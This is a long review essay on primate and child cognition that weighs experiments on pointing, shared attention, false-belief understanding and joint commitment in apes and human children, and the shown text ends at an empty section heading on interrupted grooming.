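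The chimpanzees chose correctly in 73 percent of trials when the experimenter also called their name and imitated the grunts chimpanzees make over food. They chose correctly in 53 percent of trials with the point and gaze alone, and in 46 percent with gaze and grunts but no name or point. Only the 73 percent result was reliably above chance. Performance did not change measurably over the trials, so rapid learning is an unlikely explanation. Three of the nine chimpanzees were individually above chance, or six by a more lenient statistical test.

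This result weakens the case that chimpanzees cannot use a helpful point, but Melis and colleagues' design does not support their conclusion that chimpanzees understand the intention behind it. A chimpanzee could treat an arm as a direction cue once something has caught its attention, without considering what the person wants it to know. The experiment also had no condition with the name, the grunts and the gaze but no point, so the name may have made the animals follow the experimenter's gaze rather than the point. The comparison with infants is also loose, because the infants' scores come from another study with a different apparatus.

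The experiment does show that failing this task proves little. Melis and colleagues cite a similar case in which two-year-olds used an adult's point but chose at random when another two-year-old pointed in the same way. Their random choices don't show that they cannot understand pointing, since they used the adult's point.

### Watching something together

Asking whether apes care about shared attention may be fairer than asking whether they can use a hint. People feel closer to someone after watching a video with them, and Wolf and Tomasello (2019), in *Visually attending to a video*, found a similar effect in apes. Chimpanzees and bonobos approached a person faster if the person had watched a video with them than if the person had been reading a book. Pairs of chimpanzees also spent more time in the same part of a room after watching the same screen than after watching separate ones.

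The next experiment, reported in *Human children, but not great apes, become socially closer* (Wolf and Tomasello, 2020), tested whether it mattered to viewers that both knew they were watching together. An experimenter sat in front of the participant while both watched a one-minute video. In one condition she turned and made eye contact with the participant as the video started. In the other she made eye contact only afterwards, so the participant could not tell during the video whether she knew that they were both watching. Sixty-four children of about two and a half then approached her to take a toy. They took 16.7 seconds on average if she had looked at them at the start and 33.1 seconds if she had looked only afterwards. The timing of the look made no difference for 14 chimpanzees and 5 bonobos.

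This is the best direct test of the strict definition in apes so far, because it separates watching the same thing from knowing together that both are watching it. But it works only if apes read a human glance the way human children do. Felicio and Bard (2025), in *Great ape infants' face touching and its role in social engagement*, point out that treating eye contact as a sign of engagement is typical of Western middle-class families. Touch plays more of this role in many rural and small-scale communities, and they study it in ape infants. An ape might share attention with a companion through touch but attach no importance to a stranger's glance.

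Tomasello and Carpenter watched three young chimpanzees raised by humans and never saw one spontaneously hold up an object to show it or point just to share interest. The chimpanzees did not point in response to surprising events that make infants point. They also failed to use past shared experience to work out what a person was looking at, which 14-month-olds managed in the experiment by Moll and colleagues. The contrast is striking, but three animals are a very small sample. Tomasello adds that nobody has tested whether apes keep better track of what a partner knows after joint attention than after merely looking on.

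*A Cross-Species Study of Gesture and Its Role in Symbolic Development* compared a child with Panpanzee and Panbanisha, two apes raised by people and exposed to language. Only the child would hold an object in someone's line of sight, look at the person's face and then keep the object.

### Fiona's leaf

Researchers have filmed one wild chimpanzee doing something very similar. Wilke, Lahiff and colleagues (2022), in *Declarative referential gesturing in a wild chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes)*, describe an adult female named Fiona sitting beside her mother, Sutherland, in Kibale Forest in Uganda. Fiona plucked a leaf and began "grooming" it, which chimpanzees do by handling and mouthing a leaf while peering at it closely. While her mother was looking elsewhere, Fiona held the leaf out towards her, got no clear response, and then moved it directly in front of her. When Sutherland turned her head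 to look at the leaf, Fiona took it back and carried on grooming it.

Fiona might instead have been offering food, or asking to be groomed or to play. Wilke and colleagues checked these explanations against 84 other videos of leaf grooming by 37 chimpanzees. In the 66 cases with an older animal close by, the onlooker never touched, took or ate any part of the leaf, and the local chimpanzees don't eat this kind of leaf. New grooming or play followed in only 5 of 58 cases. Onlookers looked at the leaf in 60 of the 74 cases where one could see it. Wilke and colleagues suggest that Fiona held out her leaf because her mother was not paying attention to it.

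They acknowledge that one observation cannot settle what Fiona wanted. She stopped when her mother looked, which fits a wish to be seen, but she might have wanted something else and given up. The 84 videos show what leaf grooming is usually for, but Fiona's gesture was unusual. Getting somebody to look is also only part of joint attention by Tomasello's standard, which requires both individuals to know that they are looking together.

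In Quaglia, *Humans Aren't the Only Primates Who "Share for Sharing's Sake"*, the gesture researcher Simone Pika, who was not involved in the study, agrees that Fiona's behaviour looks like declarative signalling but suggests that it may happen only in special situations or between very close individuals. Katie Slocombe, who co-authored the study, had never seen anything like it in her years of working with chimpanzees. If Fiona was sharing attention, then chimpanzees are capable of it, but we still need to explain why they do it so rarely when human infants do it all the time.

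### The rearing objection

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins object that such comparisons confound species with upbringing. This objection is strongest for pointing, because infants see people point every day. Leavens and colleagues argue that apes with a more human upbringing do point declaratively or informatively. Gua, a chimpanzee raised in a family home, pointed to her nose when asked where it was. Matata, a bonobo, sometimes pointed towards faraway noises on walks in the woods. Gua's pointing is weak evidence, because she could have answered a familiar question without wanting to share interest. Matata's is better evidence because nobody had asked her, but it is an anecdote and she may have been alarmed. *Gestural and symbolic development among apes and humans* also concludes that early exposure to language may increase declarative gesturing in apes.

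Tomasello replies that human-raised apes have been tested and still do not show things or point them out for the sake of sharing. He and Carpenter studied three young chimpanzees that had lived with people. Tomonaga and colleagues watched three others with their mothers and found no such gestures either. Unfamiliarity with humans cannot explain the second result, since those chimpanzees were interacting with their own species. Together, the studies make it unlikely that upbringing alone explains the absence of these gestures, but they cover only six animals, and living with people is not the same as growing up as a human child does.

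Only studies of whether apes understand pointing have larger samples. According to Melis and colleagues, a 2022 study by Hopkins and others found that rearing history made no difference to how 138 chimpanzees performed in the object-choice task. This counts against the objection, which Hopkins had helped to make. However, the experimenter's finger was right beside the container, most of the animals had long testing histories, and captive upbringings may differ much less from one another than from life in a family. The sanctuary chimpanzees in Uganda had only occasional contact with humans, so their success suggests that apes can use a point without a human upbringing. It also suggests that some earlier failures were due to how researchers ran the test.

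Biologists' usual contrast between upbringing and species may be too simple. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) discusses a hypothesis by Kliesch that traces the difference in attention between humans and apes to the first year of life. Young chimpanzees can soon move around and explore by themselves, but human infants are curious long before they can move around, so they learn about the world largely by watching their caregivers, and the habit lasts. On this view, the difference is real and would remain even if apes and children were given the same test. But it would come from how slowly human infants gain control of their bodies, and evolution need not have produced a separate capacity for sharing attention.

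## What apes and infants understand about other minds

Joint attention in Tomasello's strict sense requires some understanding of what a partner knows. Most primatologists accept that apes know at least something about what others see and want. They disagree about whether an ape can understand that someone else doesn't know something or is wrong about it.

The experiments concern four kinds of understanding. Suppose that Sue is watching Jake, who needs a paintbrush.

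- Seeing: the brush lies in front of Jake, and Sue realises that he can see it.
- Knowing: Jake put the brush in the shed an hour ago. He can't see it now, but Sue expects him to go to the shed.
- Ignorance: somebody tidied the brush away while Jake was out. Sue expects him to ask or look around, and it would surprise her if he walked straight to it.
- False belief: Jake left the brush in the shed, and somebody then moved it to the garage. Sue expects him to go to the shed, although she knows the brush isn't there.

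To understand ignorance or false belief, Sue has to keep Jake's view separate from the facts. In 2016 the psychologists Alia Martin and Laurie Santos proposed that other primates may not do this. On their account, an ape or monkey represents only an "awareness relation", which links another individual to something true that the individual has witnessed. Such an animal would expect Jake to go to the shed as long as the brush was still there. If somebody moved the brush without Jake seeing, the link would lapse and the animal would have no expectation about where he would go, whereas Sue would still expect him to go to the shed.

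This proposal fits most of the older evidence. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, note that earlier controlled tests of knowledge and ignorance predicted what an animal should do if it thinks somebody knows something, such as avoid food that a rival knows about, but not what it should do if it thinks somebody is ignorant.

### Competing for food

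The best-known evidence that chimpanzees understand seeing comes from an experiment by Hare and colleagues in 2000. A dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee entered a room from different sides. Both could see one piece of food, while a screen hid a second piece from the dominant. Subordinates, who risk an attack if they take what a dominant wants, went for the piece the dominant could not see. One attempt to repeat this failed and a later one succeeded. *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) attribute preferences to virtual competitors?* (Rapport Munro, Allritz and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team that succeeded attributed the earlier failure to low statistical power and problems with the method.

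The subordinates may have avoided any food a dominant had looked at. Kaminski and colleagues tested this with a game described in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*. A chimpanzee and a competitor took turns choosing from three opaque buckets, two of which contained food. Both had watched an experimenter fill one of these two, but only the chimpanzee had watched her fill the other. When the competitor chose first, from behind a screen, the chimpanzee avoided the bucket the competitor knew about, which was probably empty by then. When the chimpanzee chose first, it had no reason to prefer either bucket with food. The food was out of sight when the competitor chose, so the chimpanzee was responding to more than what the competitor could see at that moment. Kaminski and colleagues titled their 2008 paper *Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe*.

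An animal that represents only what others are aware of could pass both tests. It would expect its rival to take the food the rival is aware of, and it would not need to represent the rival's ignorance of the other piece.

Chimpanzees do less well when they have to work out what a rival likes. Rapport Munro and colleagues had chimpanzees hunt virtual prey on a touchscreen. In the first experiment, a virtual gorilla chased only dogs and a virtual elephant chased only rabbits, and each always caught its prey before the chimpanzee could. The chimpanzees then chose between two prey animals with one of these rivals present. The 15 chimpanzees tested did no better than chance, individually or as a group. But they might do better with a live rival whose tastes mattered to them.

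### Films about a mistaken actor

If apes expect somebody to act on a false belief, the awareness-relation account is wrong about them. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues tested this in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016) with 19 chimpanzees, 15 bonobos and 7 orangutans. The apes watched films of a conflict between a human actor and an ape-like character called Kong while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. In one version, Kong hid an object in one of two places as the actor watched. After the actor left, Kong moved the object to the other place and then took it away. When the actor came back and approached midway between the two places, the apes tended to look towards the one where he would wrongly expect to find the object.

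The apes had seen Kong take the object away, so they were not looking for it themselves. In a second version, the actor saw the object moved and missed only its removal. The correct place to look was now the last hiding place instead of the first, so an ape could not do well in both versions by always looking at the first or always at the last.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes objected that the apes might have seen only coloured shapes moving about, rather than a story about a person. The return of the actor's shape might then have reminded them of where the object was when that shape was last on screen. She calls such general processes of memory and attention "submentalizing" when they produce behaviour that looks like mind-reading. She suggested repeating the test with inanimate objects in place of the actor, which Krupenye's team did in *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis* (2017).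 The apes watched the key events closely but made far fewer anticipatory looks and showed no significant preference for the correct location. This counts against Heyes's explanation, though not decisively, because the apes looked ahead too rarely to reveal much about what they expected, and they may have found shapes less interesting than a fight.

Apes could also have passed by following a rule that people search for things where they last saw them. An animal could learn this rule from watching behaviour, without any idea of belief. In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation with the 2019 barrier experiment described earlier, which follows a design Heyes herself had proposed. The opaque and see-through barriers looked identical from a distance, and no ape had seen anyone else use either. An ape therefore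 had only its own experience to judge what the actor in the film could see.

Kano and colleagues tested 47 apes, 23 with the opaque barrier and 24 with the see-through one, and measured their looking in two ways. The place an ape looked at first did not differ between the groups. The other measure used the time each ape spent looking at each box while the actor reached between them:

(time on the correct box − time on the other box) ÷ (time on both)

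The correct box is the one where an actor who had missed the move would search. An ape that looked only at this box scores 1, and one that divided its time equally between the boxes scores 0. On this measure, apes that knew the barrier as opaque favoured the correct box, and the others did not (*p* = 0.033 for the difference). This is not strong evidence, because the difference appeared on only one of two measures and only 30 of the 47 apes contributed to the comparison.

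Kano and colleagues also separately analyzed the 11 apes in the opaque group that had not seen the same version of the film in 2016. These apes had an average score of 0.52, roughly what an ape would get by looking at the correct box three-quarters of the time. This repeats the original finding with a partly new group of apes, although the same research team ran both studies.

Apes have also passed a false-belief test that requires them to act. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann et al., 2017) adapted a test in which a person struggles to open a box that no longer contains his object. If he doesn't know that somebody has moved it to another box, helping him means opening that other box. As a group, the apes responded differently depending on whether the person's belief was true or false.

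Together, these results make it likely that apes expect a mistaken person to act in a specific way, which an awareness relation cannot explain. It is unclear how robust the effect is, partly because the film test is modeled on a test for human infants that other laboratories have had trouble replicating.

### Three bonobos and a partner who missed the hiding

In all of these tests but the last, the ape competes with someone or watches a film. Townrow and Krupenye asked whether apes use what they know about another mind to communicate with a cooperative partner. Their subjects were three male bonobos, Nyota (aged 25), Kanzi (43) and Teco (13).

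A bonobo sat opposite a human partner, with three upturned cups on a table between them. A second experimenter hid food under one cup while the bonobo watched. In the familiarisation trials, the partner also watched and then uncovered the food, either at once or after five seconds, and the bonobo got it. This taught the bonobos that the partner was helpful and that they did not need to point if he knew where the food was.

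In the test trials, a barrier stood between the partner and the cups while the food was being hidden. In knowledge trials he watched through a window in the barrier, which was missing in ignorance trials. The second experimenter then removed the barrier, and for ten seconds the partner behaved identically in both conditions. He looked over the cups twice, said "Hmm, where is the grape?" (or whatever the food was), and did not react if the bonobo pointed. Each bonobo had 24 ignorance trials and 24 knowledge trials over eight sessions, mixed with further familiarisation trials.

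The bonobos pointed more often when their partner had not seen the hiding (ignorance trials) than when the partner had (knowledge trials). The odds of pointing in a knowledge trial were 0.29 times the odds in an ignorance trial (95 percent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.67). At that ratio, a bonobo that pointed in half of the ignorance trials would point in about 22 percent of the knowledge trials.

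The bonobos also pointed sooner in ignorance trials, with an estimated effect on the time taken of 1.51 (interval 1.13 to 2.02). But Townrow and Krupenye's plotted times count a trial without pointing as the maximum time, so speed and frequency are not independent evidence. When the bonobos did point, they chose the right cup more often than chance in both conditions.

Townrow and Krupenye ran a control in which Nyota had no partner, to check that he was not just reaching for the food. He pointed significantly more for a partner who did not know where the food was than when nobody was there.

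Townrow and Krupenye concluded that bonobos can represent a partner's ignorance "in some form" and act on it. They left open whether the bonobos wanted to change what the partner knew or only what he did. Each time the bonobos pointed, they were also requesting food.

### The dispute over the bonobos

Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, argued that learning about rewards could explain the result. The bonobos had learned in the familiarisation trials that food arrives without pointing, and the knowledge trials looked much the same. In ignorance trials, a bonobo that did not point got food only when the partner guessed right, which happened one time in three. It might have learned that pointing helps it get food when there is a solid barrier. Or it might have known from years with people that pointing usually helps, and not pointed only where the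 experimenters had taught it that pointing was unnecessary. Tauzin therefore wants tests that are new to the animal.

If the bonobos had learned about the barrier during the test, they should have got better at distinguishing the two conditions as it went on. Townrow and Krupenye found no sign of this, though a gradual change would be hard to detect in three animals. The other version of Tauzin's objection is harder to dismiss because, in that version, the bonobos learned about the barrier before the test began.

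Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, made a different objection. They imagine that you are chained to a dungeon wall, with the key outside a window, when a stranger walks past. You have no idea what he knows, but you bang on the window and point to the key because this makes him more likely to pick it up. The bonobos could have pointed for the same reason. In knowledge trials, they expect the partner to uncover the right cup, so they have little need to point. In ignorance trials, they may have no expectation about what he will do, and pointing improves their chances whatever he would otherwise have done.

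The objection defends the awareness-relation account that Santos helped to develop. Royka and Santos also explain what would refute that account. An ape that understood that a person was ignorant could predict what the person would do, such as look for information. It should also be surprised if the person found food on the first try in one of 50 possible places. An ape with no view about the person's mind should have neither expectation.

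Townrow and Krupenye (2025) suggest in *Reply to Royka and Santos* that the bonobos may have predicted that their partner was unlikely to find the food. They think this best fits the other evidence, particularly the false-belief studies. But they agree that their experiment alone cannot completely exclude Royka and Santos's explanation, and they endorse the proposed tests.

The bonobos adjusted their pointing to what a partner had seen, but the case that they understood his ignorance depends largely on the film and helping experiments. Observations of wild chimpanzees are also inconclusive. Crockford and colleagues found in 2012 that chimpanzees gave more alarm calls about a snake when nearby group members did not know about it, but a chimpanzee with no view about what its companions knew would also have reason to call.

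### Infants in a similar test

Tauzin's letter contrasts the bonobos with the human infants tested in *Infants Produce Optimally Informative Points to Satisfy the Epistemic Needs* (Tauzin, Call and Gergely, 2024). While an 18-month-old watched, an experimenter put a wind-up clown under one cup and a dull building block under another. The cups stood one behind the other, so an ordinary point at the far cup would look like a point at the near one. To point clearly at the far cup, an infant had to raise an arm and point over the near cup, or point from the side.

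The experimenter then left. Either she or a colleague who had not seen the clown being hidden came in and said, "Where is it? Show it to me!" The 48 infants pointed at the clown's cup in 70 percent of trials with the colleague and 48 percent with the experimenter, who knew where it was. When the clown was under the far cup, they used the more careful kind of pointing in 37 percent of cases with the colleague and 24 percent with the experimenter.

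In a test with another 48 infants, someone swapped the objects either in front of the experimenter or after she had left. The infants pointed at the clown's cup in 75 percent of trials when she had missed the swap and in 51 percent when she had seen it. For the far cup, careful pointing rose from 20 percent to 54 percent.

Reward learning during the test is an unlikely explanation, because the adults responded to pointing in the same way whether or not they knew where the clown was. However, Tauzin and colleagues excluded 49 further infants from these two experiments, 45 of them because they pointed in fewer than four trials. Royka and Santos's objection also applies to infants, because an infant with no expectation about an adult who missed the swap would have as much reason to point as one who thought the adult was mistaken. Infants took more care for a mistaken adult than for an uninformed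 one, which favours a richer explanation, but the two results came from different groups of infants.

In 2020, Tauzin and colleagues gave apes a version of the cup test. The apes changed the way they pointed when the better food was farther away, but no more for an ignorant person than for one who knew. They also changed it just as much when there was no nearer food to cause confusion, so they may have been responding only to distance. The bonobos succeeded on a different measure, whether they pointed at all. Townrow and Krupenye also think that apes first need to learn that an informed partner will help without being told. On the available evidence, infants adjust both whether and how they point to what an adult knows, while apes adjust only whether they point, which is simpler.

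### Kanzi and the imaginary juice

Representing a false belief and pretending both require an animal to keep in mind a situation that it does not take to be real. Bastos and Krupenye (2026), in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, tested this ability in Kanzi, one of the three bonobos in the pointing study. Kanzi had learned to communicate with printed symbols.

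An experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty cups, pretended to pour one cup back into the jug, and asked the bonobo Kanzi, "Where's the juice?" Kanzi received no reward for correct answers. According to Why Evolution Is True's *Chimps engage with pretend objects, suggesting they have imagination* (2026), he pointed to the cup that should still have held imaginary juice in 34 of 50 trials. He did about as well with imaginary grapes in jars, choosing correctly in 31 of 45 trials.

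Kanzi might have thought there was real juice in the cup. To test this, the researchers offered him a cup of real juice beside an empty cup they had pretended to fill, and asked which he wanted. He chose the real juice in 14 of 18 trials. Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* adds that they also held the empty jug over the full cup without making the pouring movement, so both cups received some attention.

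Kanzi was wrong in nearly a third of the pretend trials, and a preference for whichever container nobody had just emptied might explain his successes. If he did follow the pretence, at least one ape can represent something it knows isn't there. That would make it more plausible that apes can also represent beliefs, but it would not show that they do. Bastos and Krupenye conclude that at least an ape raised among people can have this ability, and that it probably goes back 6 to 9 million years to the common ancestor of humans and other apes. The second conclusion is less secure because, as Why Evolution Is True notes, training in symbols may have created the ability in Kanzi.

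### Why children pass at four

In the standard spoken false-belief task, a child watches a scene with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket, and while she is out for a walk, Anne moves it to her own box. The child is then asked where Sally will look for the marble. Younger children choose the box, where the marble really is, while children from about four choose the basket. *Actions do not speak louder than words* describes the finding as highly robust, and children begin to pass several other tests of this understanding, which look quite different, at about the same age. Many psychologists therefore think that children acquire a new concept at this point, the idea that people act on what they believe to be true.

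Experiments with infants seemed to contradict this. Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported in 2007 that 25-month-olds looked ahead to the place where an actor would mistakenly search. If toddlers already understand beliefs, they may fail the spoken task because they also have to follow a story, understand the question, and resist naming the place where they know the marble is.

But the looking results have not replicated well. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to reproduce the 2007 finding in 48 two- and three-year-olds and again in 78 children aged 25 months. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) made the most informative attempt, in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*. Their team included two of the original authors and used the original films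 where possible. They tested 160 two-year-olds in two laboratories. Only about half of the children looked to where the actor was going to reach, even when they did not need to consider her beliefs.

If children do not anticipate simple actions in a test, the test cannot show whether they understand false beliefs. Kampis and colleagues' result therefore removes evidence that toddlers understand beliefs, without showing that they don't. It also weakens the comparison with apes, who took a version of the same test. The apes may have found their films more engaging, since Krupenye and colleagues included a fight to hold their attention.

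Other infant studies measure surprise instead of anticipation, for example by timing how long an infant looks at an unexpected event. Heyes attributes many of these results to what she calls perceptual novelty. As Cognition and Culture's *Is submentalizing part of the genetic tool-kit of human social cognition?* summarises it, infants look longer when the colours, shapes and movements differ more from those they remember, regardless of what anyone in the scene believes.

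Infants may also do well because they confuse another person's view with their own. Tebbe, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory*, showed infants a film in which an object rolled from one hiding place to another while a woman watched or while a curtain blocked her view. The object then reappeared from one of the two places, and the researchers measured how much the infants' pupils widened, a sign of surprise. When the woman had missed the move, the 97 nine-month-olds seemed to expect the object where she had last seen it, although they had watched it leave. The 79 eighteen-month-olds seemed to remember where it really was.

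A nine-month-old who makes this error shares the other person's mistake, so the infant could predict where that person will search without understanding that the person is mistaken. But Tebbe and colleagues found that infants who made the error were no better at predicting where the woman would reach than infants who did not. The error may help infants learn from other people, but it may not explain how they pass false-belief tests.

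### Tomasello's explanation

In *How children come to understand false beliefs* (2018), Tomasello used shared intentionality to explain why infants and apes pass some tests while only older children pass others. He argues that apes and infants can track what another individual has seen, which is often enough to predict what that individual will do, but that they do not compare the other's view with their own. To understand that Sally is wrong, a child has to see that her view and Sally's are about the same marble and cannot both be right.

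Tomasello argues that children learn to do this by sharing attention and talking with others. In joint attention, two people attend to one thing from different points of view. In conversation, a child finds that a partner misunderstands or contradicts her, and the two have to sort it out. She also needs enough self-control and working memory to handle two conflicting views at once. All this takes years, so she passes the spoken task only at four or five. In his view, apes never pass it, because they lack this kind of interaction.

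The account fits the nine-month-olds, who seemed to adopt another person's view without comparing it with their own. It also explains why children who pass a looking test may still fail a spoken one. But we would also expect much of this on the simpler view that the spoken task is just harder.

Townrow and Krupenye think their findings on bonobos challenge the account. The bonobos pointed to the right cup while taking into account that their partner had not seen it, which suggests that they had both their own knowledge and his ignorance in mind. That conclusion is probably too strong, because a bonobo could use what the partner had seen to decide whether to point, and its own memory to decide where, without ever comparing the two. Apes would provide stronger evidence against the account if they were surprised when an ignorant person guessed correctly, a reaction Royka and Santos propose to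 look for.

### Autistic children

In 2005, Tomasello and his colleagues cited autism as further evidence that understanding intentions and sharing them are different abilities. They argued that some children with autism, like great apes, understand the basics of intentional action but do not take part in activities that involve joint intentions and joint attention.

Later work has found that autistic children also differ in understanding. *Evidence of spontaneous mentalizing in children with Cornelia de Lange* (Ellis, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study by Ellis and others of social-cognitive abilities that come before the understanding of belief, including the understanding of intentions. Autistic children passed fewer of the tasks than non-autistic children of similar non-verbal mental age. This makes it less clear that autistic children differ mainly in sharing.

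A 2025 study by Ellis and colleagues compared spoken false-belief tasks with a looking task in 22 autistic children, 34 children with typical development, and two groups of nine children with genetic syndromes that often involve autistic traits. The typically developing children did best on the spoken tasks. On the looking task, the autistic children did worse than the other three groups, including the children with genetic syndromes, whose parents reported similar levels of autistic traits. Autistic children with better language did better on the spoken tasks but not on the looking task. The researchers suggest that some children may understand more than spoken tasks show, while others may reach the right answer by verbal reasoning.

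The looking task is the same kind of task as the one that Kampis and colleagues could not replicate, so a low score on it is weak evidence that a child does not understand beliefs. The groups were also small, and all the autistic children had a history of language delay, which many autistic people do not have. Neither kind of task measured whether the children formed joint goals or shared attention with a partner. This work therefore leaves the 2005 claim largely untested, and autism is not currently a clear case of understanding intentions without sharing them.

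## Joint commitment and obligation to a partner

If Marta and José are walking together and José heads home without a word, Marta may be disappointed, but she is also entitled to ask him for an explanation. She would not be entitled to ask if he were a stranger who happened to be walking beside her. Gilbert (1990), in *Walking Together*, treated going for a walk together as a model for social phenomena in general.

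Gilbert (2022) gives a later version of the theory in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, using the example of Marta and José, who are walking together. José has an obligation to Marta to keep walking, which on this account amounts to the same thing as Marta's standing, a kind of authority, to demand that he keep walking and to rebuke him if he doesn't. A passer-by may think José rude for stopping, but José has no obligation to the passer-by to keep walking.

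Gilbert attributes the obligation to a joint commitment. If Marta decides to go for a walk alone, she can drop the plan because only she made it. She and José made their commitment together, when each showed the other that they were ready to walk, so neither can cancel it alone. They don't need to promise anything, since "Shall we?" and a nod are enough. José can still leave early if Marta agrees. If he says his knee hurts and she suggests turning back, the commitment ends and neither has wronged the other.

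As Bratman notes, the obligations Gilbert describes are not essentially moral. Two burglars on their way to a house would owe it to each other to carry on, even though both ought to go home. Gilbert holds that every shared intention creates such obligations, and Bratman denies this. Psychologists don't have to settle that disagreement to ask whether a child or an ape ever treats a partner as someone it owes something to.

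### Telling a commitment from a preference

Suppose that Marta and José each badly want to keep walking together, and both know this, but neither owes the other anything. For most of the walk they would behave as a committed pair would, waiting for each other at crossings and setting off again after stopping to look at a shop window. The difference would show only when one of them lost interest or got a better offer.

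Tomasello lists behaviour that would reveal a sense of obligation, including protest, leave-taking, guilt and persisting until both partners have what they came for. The two explanations lead to different expectations:

| Situation | A partner who only wants to continue | A partner who feels committed |
|---|---|---|
| The other one stops | Tries to restart the activity or finds someone else | Also protests, but accepts a good excuse |
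| She wants to stop | Leaves | Takes leave, apologises or asks first |
| She has her reward and the other does not | Leaves | Carries on until the other has one too |

Even these signs can mislead, because a partner who protests may simply be frustrated, and one who stays to help may just be kind. The best experiments therefore compare two groups that do the same activity with a partner, where only one group has agreed to do it together.

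### What three-year-olds expect of a partner

In 2009, Gräfenhain and colleagues tested whether agreeing to play together affects how two- and three-year-olds respond when their partner stops playing. An adult played with each child, either after the two had agreed to play together or without any agreement, and then abruptly stopped. Three-year-olds tried to bring her back significantly more often if there had been an agreement. Two-year-olds made less of a distinction.

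Other experiments that Tomasello reviews found most of the remaining signs. Children protest when a partner breaks a joint commitment, but not if he excuses himself first. Frustration can't easily explain the difference, since the game stops either way. When children want to leave, they often ask permission or acknowledge that they are going. They also show guilt if they have let a partner down. They seem to begin understanding joint commitments at around three, and to understand them more deeply by about five.

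In 2012, Hamann and colleagues tested whether children would keep working for a partner. Two children operated an apparatus together, and one got her reward early. The other could get hers only if the first child kept working with nothing more to gain. Children aged three and a half readily kept working, but less readily if the two had not been working together. Children aged two and a half did not reliably help.

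An earlier study by the same research group, published in 2011, found that children of about three shared rewards much more equally after working together for them than after working side by side or simply finding them. Children usually don't begin to divide windfalls fairly until they are between five and seven. Both children also made an effort when they worked side by side, so a rule that work deserves a reward would not explain why they shared more equally after working together.

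Chimpanzees shared food just as often whether or not they had worked together to get it, mostly by letting the other take some. Greenberg and colleagues (2010) had pairs of chimpanzees work on a joint task in which one partner's reward became available midway. According to Tomasello, that partner took the food and left in almost every case.

The studies of children support Gilbert's description of how people treat their partners, at least from the age of three. But *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game* points out that research on how joint commitment develops has included only children from Western, industrialised societies. People elsewhere might not consider a partner rude for leaving without a word.

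### Three chimpanzees and an adult who stopped

An experiment by Warneken and colleagues (2006) did the most to establish the contrast with apes, but it did not vary whether there was a commitment. Toddlers and three young chimpanzees did four tasks with an adult, such as getting a toy out of an apparatus by each working one side of it. The adult then stopped for no apparent reason. Eighteen-month-old children tried in various ways to get her to start again. The human-raised chimpanzees ignored her and tried to finish the tasks alone, and none ever tried to re-engage her.

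The chimpanzees were few and only 33 to 51 months old, an age at which they may still depend on their mothers. The children's behaviour is also weaker evidence of commitment than it looks. Eighteen-month-olds try to restart a game more than a year before children reliably distinguish a partner who agreed to play from one who did not. So they may have wanted the adult to rejoin the game without feeling that she owed them anything.

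Tomasello replies that children want the partner, not just the game. In a later study by Warneken and colleagues, children tried to bring back a partner who had stopped playing, even when they could have played in much the same way alone. Nobody has run this test with apes. Such a test would show whether an ape sees its partner as more than a tool, but a child or an ape that simply likes company would pass it too.

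Bonobos have done better than the three chimpanzees. Pika and Zuberbühler (2008) described four games between bonobos and people in which the bonobo prodded the human to continue after a pause. MacLean and Hare (2013) found that bonobos preferred playing with a human and an object to playing with the object alone, and tried to re-engage a human who stopped. But when the researchers gave two bonobos an object, each preferred to play with it alone, and neither tried to re-engage the other. Tomasello concludes that apes need an especially competent and motivated partner. Bonobos may also compete over objects, which would make this a poor test of how they play with each other.

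### How apes begin and end a grooming session

Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing joint commitment as a process in great apes*, studied commitment through grooming and rough play, which apes do every day and which need no object. They distinguish commitment as a *product*, the feeling of obligation that people have once they are committed, from commitment as a *process*, the exchange of signals by which partners arrive at a commitment and later release each other from it. For example, two people who stop for a chat first make eye contact and say hello. To end it, they say "okay" a few times, mention something they have to do, and say goodbye. An observer can time these phases without knowing what anyone feels.

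The researchers looked for such phases in 1,242 natural play and grooming interactions among captive bonobos and chimpanzees. In one case, a bonobo named Kelele sat down beside another, Diwani. They exchanged looks and gestures for almost 40 seconds, with Diwani repeatedly presenting an arm, until Kelele began to groom it. Another pair looked at each other and began grooming within three seconds. A chimpanzee named Roy walked up to another, Conan, and started grooming him without first exchanging looks or gestures.

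An entry phase, in which partners exchanged looks or signals, occurred in 90 percent of the bonobos' interactions and 69 percent of the chimpanzees'. Exit phases occurred in 92 percent of the bonobos' interactions and 86 percent of the chimpanzees'. Both phases lasted between 11 and 17 seconds on average.

The figures for exits are less impressive than they seem, because a look from one ape was enough to count. Among the exits that the researchers classified further, only one partner looked or signaled in 29 percent of the bonobos' and 39 percent of the chimpanzees'. Both partners looked at each other or exchanged signals in 51 percent and 39 percent, respectively. An ape that glances at its partner before walking off may be taking leave or checking that it is safe to go.

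People usually take more trouble over greetings and goodbyes with strangers and superiors than with friends and equals, so Heesen and colleagues also examined the apes' relationships. With close companions, bonobos were less likely to have an exit phase than with distant ones, and their entries and exits were shorter. Chimpanzees showed no such pattern, and differences in rank had no clear effect in either species. The researchers favor the explanation that apes are more alert around animals they know less well, which would account for the pattern without any sense of obligation. They do not think that bonobos care about each other's reputation as people do.

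### When something interrupts the grooming

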